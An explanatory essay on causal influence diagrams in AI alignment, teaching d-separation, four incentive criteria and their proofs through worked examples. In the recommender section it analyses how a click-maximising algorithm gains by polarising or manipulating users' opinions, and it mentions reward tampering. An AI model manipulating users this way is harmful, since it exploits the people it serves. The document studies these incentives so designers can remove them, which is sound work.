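# Why graphical incentive criteria are easier to learn than other alignment theory toolkits

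## What an incentive diagram is and how the cost of learning a theory can be compared

Causal incentive analysis is a method for working out what an AI system would do better by knowing, which changes it would respond to, and which parts of its environment it would benefit from controlling. An analyst draws the system, its objective and its environment as a diagram of nodes and arrows, called a causal influence diagram (CID), and reads the answers off the arrows. Tom Everitt and a changing group of colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, have developed the method since 2019 and applied it to problems such as recommender systems that could manipulate their users and agents that could tamper with their own reward. The method belongs to AI alignment theory, which tries to say in mathematical terms when an AI system will do what people want. Some other approaches in the field look much more difficult,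 such as those based on mathematical logic, sets of probability distributions or algebraic geometry.

The claim is that incentive analysis is easier to learn than other alignment theory toolkits because its results reduce to following paths in a diagram, with no research-level mathematics. No single author seems to have put it in quite those words, but the parts are easy to find. Howard and Matheson introduced influence diagrams in 1984, before their use in AI safety, and promised a representation "easily understood by people in all walks of life" (*Influence Diagrams*, reprinted in a journal in 2005). Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, aimed to provide a "simple and systematic method" that answers questions about incentives "directly from the graph". In the same year, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling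 AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, hoped their diagrams would serve as an "accessible and visual introduction" to the main proposals for safe advanced AI. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues opened a 2023 series of posts on causality and AI safety by promising to keep jargon down so that researchers from many backgrounds could follow.

All of these statements come from people who built the method, and they concern drawing and reading diagrams, not proving theorems about them. Comparing the method with other theories requires separate evidence.

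### A lawn, a forecast and a newspaper

One small diagram is enough to introduce the concepts. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a later post of the 2023 series, describe a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn. Before deciding he sees the weather forecast, and he also sees whether the newspaper has come. The diagram has five nodes and five arrows:

- weather → forecast
- weather → grass
- forecast → sprinkler
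- newspaper → sprinkler
- sprinkler → grass

The sprinkler is a *decision* node. The greenness of the grass is a *utility* node, which Mr Jones wants to maximise. Weather, forecast and newspaper are *chance* nodes, which he does not choose. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for a direct cause, while an arrow into a decision stands for information the agent has when deciding. The missing arrow from weather to sprinkler therefore means that Mr Jones does not see the day's weather in advance. The graph must also have no cycles, meaning that no route along the arrows may return to its starting point, so he cannot look at the resulting grass before he decides whether to water it. Researchers still use this vocabulary, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), on the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, gives essentially the same definition.

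*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains in a footnote that an arrow means a causal mechanism may exist, not that it must, so the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows. An arrow from weather to forecast allows for a forecaster who ignores the weather and tosses a coin. Omitting an arrow from newspaper to grass is a much stronger assumption, because it rules out even the yellow patch left by a paper lying on the lawn.

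To add numbers to the diagram, suppose (the figures are invented) that 60% of days are sunny and the rest are rainy, that the forecast is right 80% of the time whatever the weather, and that the newspaper arrives on 90% of mornings, regardless of everything else. The score is 1 if Mr Jones waters the lawn on a sunny day or leaves it alone on a rainy one, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what he does for each thing he might observe. Two possible forecasts and two possible newspaper states make four situations, with two actions in each, so he has 2⁴ = 16 policies, not counting those that randomise. The *expected utility* of a policy is its average score. Watering every day has an expected utility of 0.6. Watering only when the forecast is for sun has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8, and no other policy does better, so it is an *optimal* policy. Without the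 forecast, the best he can do is 0.6. A variable's *value of information* is how much more expected utility an agent can attain by observing it before deciding, which for the forecast is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

A diagram with its numbers filled in is called a *structural causal influence model*. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) built its theory on it. All randomness is placed in hidden background variables, one per node and independent of each other. Every node except the decision has a function that computes its value from its parents and its own background variable. For the forecast, the background variable is a weighted coin that lands on "right" 80% of the time, and the function copies the weather if the coin shows "right" and reverses it otherwise. The agent chooses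 the decision's function, which is its policy, and the model then fixes the probability of everything else.

The word "causal" matters for *interventions*, which set a variable by force and cut the arrows into it. If Mr Jones reads a genuine forecast of sun, the probability of sun rises from 60% to about 86% (0.48 divided by 0.56). If a prankster rewrites the forecast to read "sun" every day, the probability stays at 60%, because the weather influences the forecast and not the other way round. The sprinkler still comes on, since it depends on the forecast, and Mr Jones's average score drops to 0.6. Someone who understands this difference between seeing a value and setting it, along with basic conditional probability, has most of the background that the path rules assume.

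### Reading independence from paths

Much of the analysis relies on one of those rules, d-separation. It uses the arrows alone to determine whether learning X can still give someone information about Y once they know the values of certain variables. The method is to follow every path between X and Y, ignoring which way the arrows point, and to look at each node along the way together with its two neighbours. The arrows between these three nodes can form only three patterns. The alarm in the examples below comes from Everitt and colleagues, who take it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

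- **Chain**, X → W → Y. A burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. Someone who already knows that the alarm rang learns nothing more about the call by hearing of the burglar.
- **Fork**, X ← W → Y. Rain brings out umbrellas and slows the traffic. Umbrellas predict slow traffic, but only for someone who does not know that it is raining.
- **Collider**, X → W ← Y. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm. The two have nothing to do with each other, yet once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

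In a chain or a fork, knowing the middle node blocks the path. A collider blocks the path by default, but knowing the middle node, or anything downstream of it such as the security company's call, opens it. A set of known variables *d-separates* X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Colliders are counterintuitive, and a learner who expects knowledge only to block paths will get them wrong.

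The newspaper gives Mr Jones no further information about the grass if he knows the forecast and his own decision about the sprinkler, because both paths between the newspaper and the grass are blocked. The path newspaper → sprinkler → grass is a chain, and it is blocked because he knows its middle node, the sprinkler. The longer path is newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass. The sprinkler is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but the forecast is the middle of a chain and he knows that too, which blocks the path. The forecast does give him information about the grass, because forecast ← weather → grass is a fork and he does not know its middle node, the weather.

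A newcomer can learn d-separation from the general literature on causality, since the rule is not specific to alignment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, also uses it to read independences from a diagram. The rule has a guarantee in both directions, which Everitt and colleagues credit to work by Verma and Pearl (1988), Geiger and Pearl (1990), and Meek (1995). If a set of variables d-separates X from Y, the two are independent given that set for every choice of probabilities in the diagram. If it does not, at least one choice makes them dependent given that set.

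### What a diagram can rule out

If the forecast's accuracy drops to 50%, it is as uninformative as a coin toss. Mr Jones can then do no better than water every day, and the forecast's value of information falls from 0.2 to zero. The diagram's arrows stay the same, so the diagram can show that the forecast might be valuable but not that it is.

A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one way of filling in its numbers produces that incentive. The 80% case is enough to prove that the lawn diagram admits value of information for the forecast. The diagram does not admit it for the newspaper, because no choice of numbers would produce it. Negative verdicts are therefore stronger than positive ones, which show only that an incentive is possible. Negative verdicts are also often the more useful ones for safety work, because a designer who has drawn the diagram correctly can rule out an incentive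 without measuring anything.

A *graphical criterion* is a test that uses only the diagram's arrows, not the numbers behind them. It is *sound* if everything it rules out is impossible, and *complete* if it rules out everything that the graph alone can rule out. Suppose an analyst looking for valuable information rules out every variable that does not cause the grass to change. That test is unsound, because if Mr Jones had never subscribed to a forecast, the forecast would affect nothing in his garden, but he would still gain by seeing it. Ruling out only the variables with no connection to the grass, in either direction along the arrows, would be sound but incomplete, because it does not rule out the newspaper, which is connected to the grass through the sprinkler. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that their criteria for four kinds of incentive are sound and complete when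 the diagram has a single decision.

### The theories on the other side of the comparison

Logic-based agent foundations studies agents as formal reasoners. A central example is the question in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) of whether programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round of that game without being identical copies or open to exploitation. Vanessa Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for non-realizability, the problem of how an agent should learn and act when the true environment is not among its initial hypotheses. Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed and that covers neural networks. It bears on what sorts of models get learned and how the learning proceeds, the two questions that open AXRP's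 *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

These questions differ from the one about incentives and from each other. A theory can be easier to learn because it uses a better method or because it addresses a more tractable question, and comparing difficulty alone will not distinguish the two.

### Using, checking and extending

The effort needed to learn a theory depends heavily on whether learning it means being able to use, check or extend it. *Using* a result means applying it, as stated, to a new case. *Checking* it means following the proof closely enough to notice if a step fails. *Extending* the theory means proving a new result.

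The newspaper exercise was an example of using a theory. PyCID, a Python library described in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, computes d-separation and applies the graphical criteria automatically, so the user only has to draw the diagram. According to Everitt and colleagues' paper on safety frameworks, a directed path should lead from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y, and the graph must not d-separate variables that are in fact dependent. The modeller still has to choose which variables to include and whether to merge or split them, which takes judgement about the system but hardly any mathematics.

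Watanabe's introductory page, *singular learning theory*, describes the route of the proofs as "an extremely difficult journey" from algebraic geometry back to statistics, by way of the resolution theorem, zeta functions, Schwartz distributions and empirical process theory. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, says that basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus are enough for the key points, with no prior algebraic geometry. These descriptions can both be accurate, since Watanabe is talking about deriving the results and Carroll about understanding them. Comparing the newspaper exercise with Watanabe's page therefore doesn't settle which theory is easier to learn.

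Infra-Bayesianism shows the same spread in the mathematics it requires. The introductory post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes its main point with a betting game and elementary probability, while the outline in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* reaches "various important topologies" by its third part. One reader, commenting on *untangling infrabayesianism*, reports being lost in topology beyond the definition of an open set, but still finds the problem and the reason for the solution clear, and asks whether the heavy mathematics is necessary. This is only one comment, but it describes someone who has reached one level and cannot get to the next.

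A fair comparison therefore considers the same level of learning for each theory, either using its results or proving them. This distinction matters for incentive analysis too, because proving that its criteria are complete involves constructing whole models, while using them involves tracing paths in a diagram.

"Research-level mathematics" here means definitions and theorems that students normally first meet in graduate courses or research papers, after calculus, linear algebra, probability and a first course in logic or discrete mathematics. The resolution of singularities clearly qualifies, while conditional probability and paths in a graph clearly do not. Löb's theorem, on which Barasz and colleagues rely, states that if a formal system proves "if P is provable then P", it proves P. It is a borderline case because an undergraduate may have seen it in a second logic course.

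A theory can be hard to learn because it draws on many subjects, even if it requires little depth in each. *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares's reading guide for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has changed little since 2015. It lists computation, logic and probability as the basics for agent foundations, and describes the work as "much more like pure mathematics" than software engineering. It also quotes advice from Scott Garrabrant, who found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. On that advice, a newcomer needs a little of many subjects.

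Work with few prerequisites can still be difficult. A problem can require only school mathematics to state and still remain unsolved by everyone who tries it. Extending any of these theories takes originality, which courses don't supply, so for that kind of work the claim about research-level mathematics can only be about what a newcomer must have studied before starting.

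## Reading four kinds of incentive from a diagram with one decision

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four kinds of incentive for an agent that makes a single decision, and they prove a test for each based on paths in the diagram. The single-decision setting still covers supervised learning, as well as agents that act over many time steps, provided the analyst treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision.

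Mr Jones's forecast had one of the four, value of information. *Value of control* is what the agent would gain by setting a variable instead of seeing it. A *response incentive* exists when every optimal policy reacts to changes in a variable. An *instrumental control incentive* exists when the agent's decision affects its utility through the variable.

### A coin and a guess

Someone tosses a fair coin, and an agent guesses heads or tails. The agent earns 1 if the guess matches the coin and 0 if not. The diagram has arrows to the reward from both the coin and the guess. If the agent sees the coin before guessing, the diagram also has an arrow from the coin to the guess.

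An agent that sees the coin can copy it and earn 1 every time, while one that doesn't earns 0.5 on average, whatever it guesses. Seeing the coin is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model as its first example, with the quality of a university application in place of the coin and a predicted grade in place of the guess.

In symbols, let D be the decision, U the utility, and max E[U] the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. Then for a variable X:

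value of information of X = (max E[U] with the arrow X → D) − (max E[U] without it)

The definition covers variables the agent already sees, where the analyst removes the arrow to the decision, and variables it does not see, where the analyst adds one. The definition excludes anything downstream of the decision, because an arrow back to the decision would create a cycle.

The path test is Theorem 9 of *Agent Incentives*. A decision's *observations* are the nodes with arrows into it. The diagram admits value of information for X unless the decision and its other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision. The coin passes because its arrow goes directly to the reward, with no node in between that could block the path. An observation that passes is *requisite*, and one that fails, like Mr Jones's newspaper, is *nonrequisite*.

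A learner can run this test without drawing the extra arrow X → D, because any path that starts with that arrow is blocked. If the path continues forwards from the decision, the decision blocks it, because it is known and is the middle of a chain. If the path turns back from the decision to another observation, the decision is a known collider and leaves the path open, but the observation blocks it.

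### Which changes every optimal policy reacts to

Suppose a policy produces the decision D, and would produce D(x) if someone set the variable X to x. The policy *responds* to X if D(x) ≠ D for at least one value x and at least one setting of the hidden background variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains that the agent cannot adapt its policy to these changes in X, although its decision may still change.

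An agent that sees the coin has only one optimal policy, which is to guess the side showing. If someone turns the coin over before the agent looks, the guess changes too, so the coin has a response incentive.

A variable has a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds to it. Suppose the agent cannot see the coin but can see a lamp that glows red or blue at random. Guessing heads on red and tails on blue responds to the lamp and earns 0.5, the most any policy can earn. But always guessing heads also earns 0.5 without responding to the lamp, so the lamp has no response incentive. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, informally describes variables with a response incentive as the ones that influence the optimal agent's decisions. That is a good summary except when there are several optimal policies and only some of them respond to the variable.

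To apply the path test (Theorem 12), the analyst first deletes every arrow into the decision from a nonrequisite observation, which leaves the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. The diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision, meaning a route that follows every arrow forwards. In the lawn diagram, this deletes the arrow from newspaper to sprinkler but keeps the path weather → forecast → sprinkler. Mr Jones may therefore have an incentive to respond to both the forecast and the weather, even though he never observes the weather directly.

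Designers sometimes want a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which an AI system should respond to when someone presses it.

### What the agent would gain by setting a variable

For value of control, the agent chooses its policy and also a new function g that produces X:

value of control of X = (max E[U] over policies and functions g) − (max E[U] over policies alone)

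The new function g may use only X's parents and its background variable, so that it respects the diagram, but it does not have to be a constant. In the lawn example, Mr Jones scores 0.8 with a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Because the weather is a parent of the forecast, g can make the forecast match the weather exactly. He would then score 1, so control of the forecast is worth 0.2. If he could only fix the forecast at "sun" or at "rain", doing so would lower his score, because the forecast would no longer carry any information about the weather.

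The coin again shows how "admits" differs from "has". An agent that sees the coin already earns 1 every time, so it would gain nothing by controlling it. The diagram still admits value of control for the coin, because control would help under other rewards. If matching heads earned 2 and matching tails earned 1, copying the coin would earn 1.5 on average, while fixing the coin on heads and guessing heads would earn 2.

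The diagram admits value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node (Theorem 16). The newspaper fails this test because its only directed path to the grass starts with the arrow that the minimal reduction deletes.

Value of control doesn't depend on what the agent can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to cause a resignation. Because this gain is a poor guide to how the program will play, they introduced a narrower concept that excludes such cases.

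### What the agent can influence and profit from

That concept is the instrumental control incentive, and its definition is the hardest of the four. Everitt and colleagues lead up to it with a system that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The post affects the user's opinion, and the post and the opinion both affect how often the user clicks. Suppose that political posts polarise the user and apolitical posts leave the user's opinion unchanged, and that the clicks per hour are as follows (the figures are invented):

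| | Opinion unchanged | Opinion polarised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apolitical post | 4 | 6 |
| Political post | 3 | 7 |

Apolitical posts lead to 4 clicks and political posts to 7, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. To test whether the system gains clicks through its effect on the user's opinion, we keep the political post but give the user the opinion they would have held after an apolitical one. The table gives 3 clicks for that combination. Since 3 differs from 7, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

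This is a *nested counterfactual*, a "what if" inside a "what if". It differs from swapping the posts, which would give 4 clicks. Neither choice of post can produce the combination that gives 3, so a learner has to imagine the decision taking two values at once. Everitt and colleagues explain this in their 2023 post by describing an agent with two copies of its decision, one that acts only through the variable of interest and one that acts on everything else.

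In symbols, X(d) is the value that X would take if someone forced the decision to be d. U(X(d)) is the utility that would result if X took that value and everything else, including the agent's actual decision, went on as before. Given what the agent observes, X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy:

E[U(X(d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

The 2021 definition does not specify which d this means. A learner can find the answer in the 2020 version by Carey and colleagues, which requires the inequality for at least one alternative decision d, in at least one situation that can occur. The 2020 wording also differs slightly in that it lets the situation vary from one optimal policy to the next, while the 2021 wording fixes the situation first. The path test is the same for both.

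The test for an instrumental control incentive, Theorem 18, is the easiest of the four. A diagram admits this incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Checking for this path requires neither d-separation nor the minimal reduction.

An agent can also change a variable without having this incentive. Suppose political posts get 7 clicks and apolitical posts get 4, regardless of the user's opinion. The optimal policy still shows political posts and polarises the user, but restoring the user's old opinion would leave the clicks at 7. The change of opinion is then a side effect, which the definition is meant to exclude.

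### A grade predictor that sees the applicant's school

Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university would like accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently because of their gender or race. The diagram has seven arrows:

- race → high school
- high school → education
- education → grade
- grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade
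- gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The model takes the applicant's high school and gender as inputs, but not their race. As in the lawn diagram, the missing arrows represent the strong assumptions. In this hypothetical group of students, gender has no effect on grades, and race affects them only through the school.

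The analyst starts with the minimal reduction. There are two paths from gender to accuracy. The first is gender → predicted grade → accuracy, which is blocked because the decision, predicted grade, is known. The second is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The decision is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path there, but high school is a fork, so knowing it blocks the path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, like the newspaper, and the analyst removes its arrow to predicted grade. The arrow from high school to predicted grade stays, because nothing known blocks high school → education → grade → accuracy.

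The minimal reduction contains the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. It admits none on gender. A predictor has no incentive to treat men and women differently, though it still could, since the original diagram has an arrow from gender to the prediction.

The diagram admits a response incentive on race but not value of information for it. Every path from race to accuracy starts with race → high school, and observing the school blocks them all. Since the model already receives the applicant's school as an input, adding their race wouldn't improve the prediction. But if an applicant's race had been different, they might have gone to a different school, and the prediction would have changed with the school.

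Suppose the designer now removes the model's access to the high school. A directed path no longer leads from race to the predicted grade, so race cannot have a response incentive. But the school is no longer a known node, which opens the path race → high school → education → grade → accuracy, and race now admits value of information. A model without access to the school could use the applicant's race if it were given that information.

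Invented numbers illustrate the reversal. Suppose two racial groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other attend a strong school, while the rest attend a weak one. At the strong school 70% of students get high grades, compared with 30% at the weak school. A model given the school predicts grades correctly 70% of the time, with or without race. A model given neither is right 50% of the time, and a model given only race is right 62% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The value of information of race is therefore zero in the original design and 0.12 after the change. The redesign also lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, from 70% to 50%, which the diagram cannot show.

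The path rules determine which incentives are possible in each design, but someone still has to choose a definition of fairness, and there is dispute over which incentives matter for it. Everitt and colleagues use *counterfactual fairness*, under which a decision is unfair if changing the applicant's race would have changed it. They prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when race has a response incentive, which counts against the original design. Carey and colleagues mention the criticism that some of these influences are acceptable when they pass through a feature that is reasonable to use. They also describe a stricter test, under which there is an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. By that test, neither design gives the model an incentive to be unfair about race.

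The value of information in the redesigned system is also a practical concern because, as Everitt and colleagues note, a model can gain access to a sensitive attribute through unexpected correlations with its other inputs. If the designer later adds the applicant's postcode, for example, the model might be able to infer race from it.

### A recommender that earns clicks

The second example in *Agent Incentives* extends the political posts to a fuller diagram. An algorithm chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible, using an approximate model of the user's original opinions. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, and they do not want it to polarise users so that they click more predictably. The arrows are:

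- original opinions → model of opinions
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- model of opinions → posts
- posts → influenced opinions
- influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The algorithm observes only the model of opinions. This observation is requisite because the path model of opinions ← original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks is open, so the minimal reduction is the same as the original diagram.

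The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks runs from the decision to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the algorithm could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies the same concept to media recommenders that learn by trial and error, and concludes that manipulating users' opinions is an instrumental goal for them. The original opinions admit value of control, since arrows lead from them to clicks, but no instrumental control incentive, because the algorithm cannot change what the user thought before seeing the posts.

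The designers can remove the incentive by rewarding the algorithm for *predicted* clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Predicted clicks then depend on the posts and the model of opinions, and no arrow leaves influenced opinions. Because no path now runs from posts to utility through influenced opinions, the algorithm no longer has an instrumental control incentive on them. It still has one on predicted clicks, so it will still choose posts that suit the user. The arrow from posts to influenced opinions remains, so the posts can still change opinions, but the algorithm gains no utility from the change.

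The verdict depends on the claim that no arrow runs from influenced opinions to predicted clicks. The model has to predict what the original user would click on, without the effect of the posts they have read since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. If the training data instead come from people whose opinions earlier posts have already shifted, an accurate diagram may need the missing arrow, which would restore the incentive. Carey and colleagues add that the lack of an incentive on one variable offers little protection if another variable acts as its proxy, because an incentive on the proxy could lead to the same behaviour.

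The analyst also has to know which node is the objective. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes finding this out by experiment. In the recommender's case, engineers would cut the effect of opinions on clicks, then check whether the algorithm still changes its policy when they alter how users form opinions. If it stops adapting, opinions were only a means to clicks.

The table below lists the nodes that admit each incentive in each of the four designs, leaving out the decision and utility nodes. Fox and colleagues report several of the entries, and the rest follow from the path tests.

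| Incentive | Grade predictor | Without access to school | Recommender | With predicted clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | high school, education, grade | race, high school, education, grade | original opinions, model of opinions | model of opinions |
| Response incentive | race, high school | none | original opinions, model of opinions | original opinions, model of opinions |
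| Value of control | race, high school, education, grade | race, high school, education, grade | original opinions, model of opinions, influenced opinions | original opinions, model of opinions |
| Instrumental control incentive | none | none | influenced opinions | none |

Under the value of information criterion, the user's original opinions no longer qualify when the recommender's objective is predicted clicks. Influenced opinions no longer affect the objective, so the original opinions affect it only through the model of opinions, which the algorithm already has. The redesigned algorithm therefore has no incentive to gather more information about the user than the model contains. That may be good for privacy, but it also means the algorithm gains nothing from detecting errors in the model.

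### A proof that follows arrows

Some of the proofs are also easy. Everitt and colleagues take a few lines to prove the soundness half of Theorem 18, which states that if no directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node, then X has no instrumental control incentive, whatever numbers fill in the diagram.

The proof relies on the fact that forcing one variable to change cannot affect another variable if no directed path leads from the first to the second. We can show this by going through the nodes in the order of the arrows. If a node is not downstream of the change, neither are its parents, so its function receives the same inputs as before and returns the same value.

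Now suppose no directed path goes from D through X to a utility node. Then there is either no directed path from D to X or none from X to any utility node, since otherwise the analyst could join the two paths end to end.

1. If no path leads from D to X, then forcing the decision to be d leaves X as it was, so X(d) = X. Setting X to the value it already has changes nothing, so U(X(d)) = U.
2. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then forcing X to take any value at all leaves the utility as it was. This includes the value X(d), so again U(X(d)) = U.

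The two sides are equal for every setting of the background variables, so their averages are equal in every situation. The inequality in the definition therefore never holds, and X has no instrumental control incentive.

The argument uses functions, directed paths and a simple induction. It needs probability only for the averages at the end. A reader who understands the definition can check every step, including the unstated step in the published proof that setting X to its existing value changes nothing.

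The soundness proofs for response incentives and value of control take more work because they rely on the minimal reduction, which can delete several arrows at once. This could be risky. If the agent sees two perfect copies of the coin, it can lose either one without harm, but losing both lowers its expected reward by 0.5. The path test keeps both arrows because each copy remains connected to the reward through the unseen coin. If the copies were imperfect, both could be useful. To show that the test's deletions are always safe together, Everitt and colleagues prove a lemma that some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. The proof combines several d-separation statements into one and then compares conditional expectations. It is harder to follow but still uses methods from an undergraduate probability course. The completeness proofs, which show that the tests rule out everything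 they could, require more construction.

### What the software does

PyCID automates the path-tracing. Fox and colleagues enter the grade predictor as a list of seven arrows and name its decision and utility nodes. One function call then lists every node that admits a given incentive, and another draws the diagram with those nodes coloured. When a single line of code removes the model's access to the high school, the program finds no node that admits a response incentive.

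None of this requires numbers. If the user supplies them, PyCID can also find an optimal policy and calculate its expected utility and the value of information. Fox and colleagues left quantifying response and instrumental control incentives to future versions, along with analysing incentives in diagrams with several decisions.

The page for *PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's library, offers tutorials that run in a web browser without installation, including one on incentive analysis. The library's incentive functions are still for diagrams with one decision. It seems to have changed little in recent years. In 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code update as September 2023. Newer versions require variable names in formulas to match the capitalisation in the diagram, so some of the code printed in the 2021 paper needs small corrections to run.

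### What a user has to know

The four tests require different amounts of background, but none uses calculus or linear algebra. To check for an instrumental control incentive, a user only has to follow arrows forwards. Checking for value of information requires d-separation, so the user must know enough conditional probability to understand what it means for two variables to be independent once others are known. To check for a response incentive or value of control, the user needs d-separation to find the minimal reduction, and then only has to follow directed paths.

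The definitions are harder than the tests, and their order of difficulty is different. Value of information and value of control each compare two maximum scores, which can be explained with the example of guessing a coin flip. Response incentives require attention to the word "every" in the definition and to the fact that the policy stays fixed. The instrumental control incentive has the easiest test, but its definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is probably the most difficult idea at this level. PyCID users can get the right list of nodes without learning that idea, but they can then easily take "no instrumental control incentive on opinions" to mean that the recommender won't influence people's opinions.

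## Proving that the path rules miss nothing

To prove that a path test is complete, someone has to show how to choose numbers that produce the incentive in any diagram that passes the test, so the proof has to give a general method for building models.

Everitt and colleagues give a construction for the instrumental control incentive that takes only a few lines. It starts with a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other variable is 0. The agent therefore chooses 1 and earns 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the utility would be 0, so X has the incentive.

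Value of information needs a cleverer recipe, and the first published attempt at a proof had a gap in it.

### Why dependence is not enough

If the known variables do not d-separate an observation from the utility, then at least one choice of probabilities makes the utility depend on that observation. This dependence does not by itself prove that the agent could gain by seeing the observation.

An agent's payoff can depend on a variable even when observing that variable is worth nothing to the agent. Two sets of invented payoffs for the coin-guessing diagram show this. Suppose the agent gets 2 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, whatever it guesses. Seeing the coin would tell the agent its payoff but wouldn't help it choose a guess, because all guesses are equally good. Or suppose the agent gets 1 for heads, and 0 or 2 with equal probability for tails, again whatever it guesses.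 The payoff still depends on the coin, but the expected payoff is 1 for both sides. A completeness proof therefore has to produce a model in which seeing the variable raises the utility that the best policy can reach.

Nielsen and Jensen published an attempted proof in 1999, and Everitt and colleagues point out two faults in it. First, the test treats all the agent's observations as known, including the one being tested. Taken literally, this rules out every observation, because someone who already knows a variable learns nothing by hearing it again. In the grade predictor, it would rule out the applicant's high school, which is the model's only useful input. Excluding the tested observation from the known variables fixes this. Second, the proof takes the shortcut described above. Nielsen and Jensen showed that the utility depends on the observation and concluded that the agent needs it.

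Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proved in 1998 that the path test, which users can learn in an afternoon, is sound. Everitt and colleagues proved that it is also complete, so nobody can improve on it. Their proof first circulated in 2019 and is, to their knowledge, the first correct proof of completeness. Two other groups found the result independently in 2020.

### Paying the agent to name a hidden coin

The correct proof relies on the *exclusive-or* of two bits, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. In the smallest example, Z and V are fair coins with sides marked 0 and 1, and W is their exclusive-or. The agent sees Z and W but not V, and it earns 1 for naming V correctly. The diagram has six arrows:

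- Z → W
- V → W
- Z → guess
- W → guess
- V → reward
- guess → reward

The coins can land in four ways, each with probability 1/4.

| Z | V | W | How the agent works out V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | W is 0, so V equals Z: name 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | W is 1, so V differs from Z: name 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | W is 1, so V differs from Z: name 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | W is 0, so V equals Z: name 1 |

An agent that sees both Z and W always names V correctly and earns 1. Suppose it sees only W, and W is 0. The coins must have landed as in the first row or the last, and V is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The same happens when W is 1, so the agent earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. The value of information of Z is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

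Z is no use without W either, since Z and V are separate coins. The example shows how the collider rule affects the agent's reward. The path Z → W ← V → reward is closed until the agent knows W, which opens it.

In a larger diagram the path may pass through several colliders. With two, it could be Z → W₁ ← T → W₂ ← V → reward, where T is another fair coin, W₁ is the exclusive-or of Z and T, and W₂ is the exclusive-or of T and V. Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, an agent that sees Z, W₁ and W₂ can calculate:

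Z ⊕ W₁ ⊕ W₂ = Z ⊕ (Z ⊕ T) ⊕ (T ⊕ V) = V

The calculation works because any bit combined with itself gives 0, so Z and T cancel. The agent does need Z. Whatever the result of the three tosses, if all three coins are turned over, W₁ and W₂ stay the same because each compares two coins that have both changed, but V flips. V is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 for any values of W₁ and W₂, so an agent without Z earns 0.5. The same argument covers any number of colliders.

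The rest of the recipe copies values along paths. If the agent sees something downstream of a collider instead of the collider itself, the nodes in between copy the collider's value. Other nodes carry the agent's guess to the utility node, and every variable off these paths is set to 0.

Everitt and colleagues write the construction with the values −1 and 1 and multiply them, which is equivalent because the product of two signs shows whether they agree. Multiplication also allows a third value, 0, which makes any product 0. They use this value to prove that the test for response incentives is complete. If someone forces X to 0, the information that passes through X disappears, so the agent can no longer match the hidden coin and its decision must sometimes change. Completeness for value of information follows as a special case. If X is normally 0, the same model shows that the agent can gain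 by setting X to 1, which proves the harder case of value of control.

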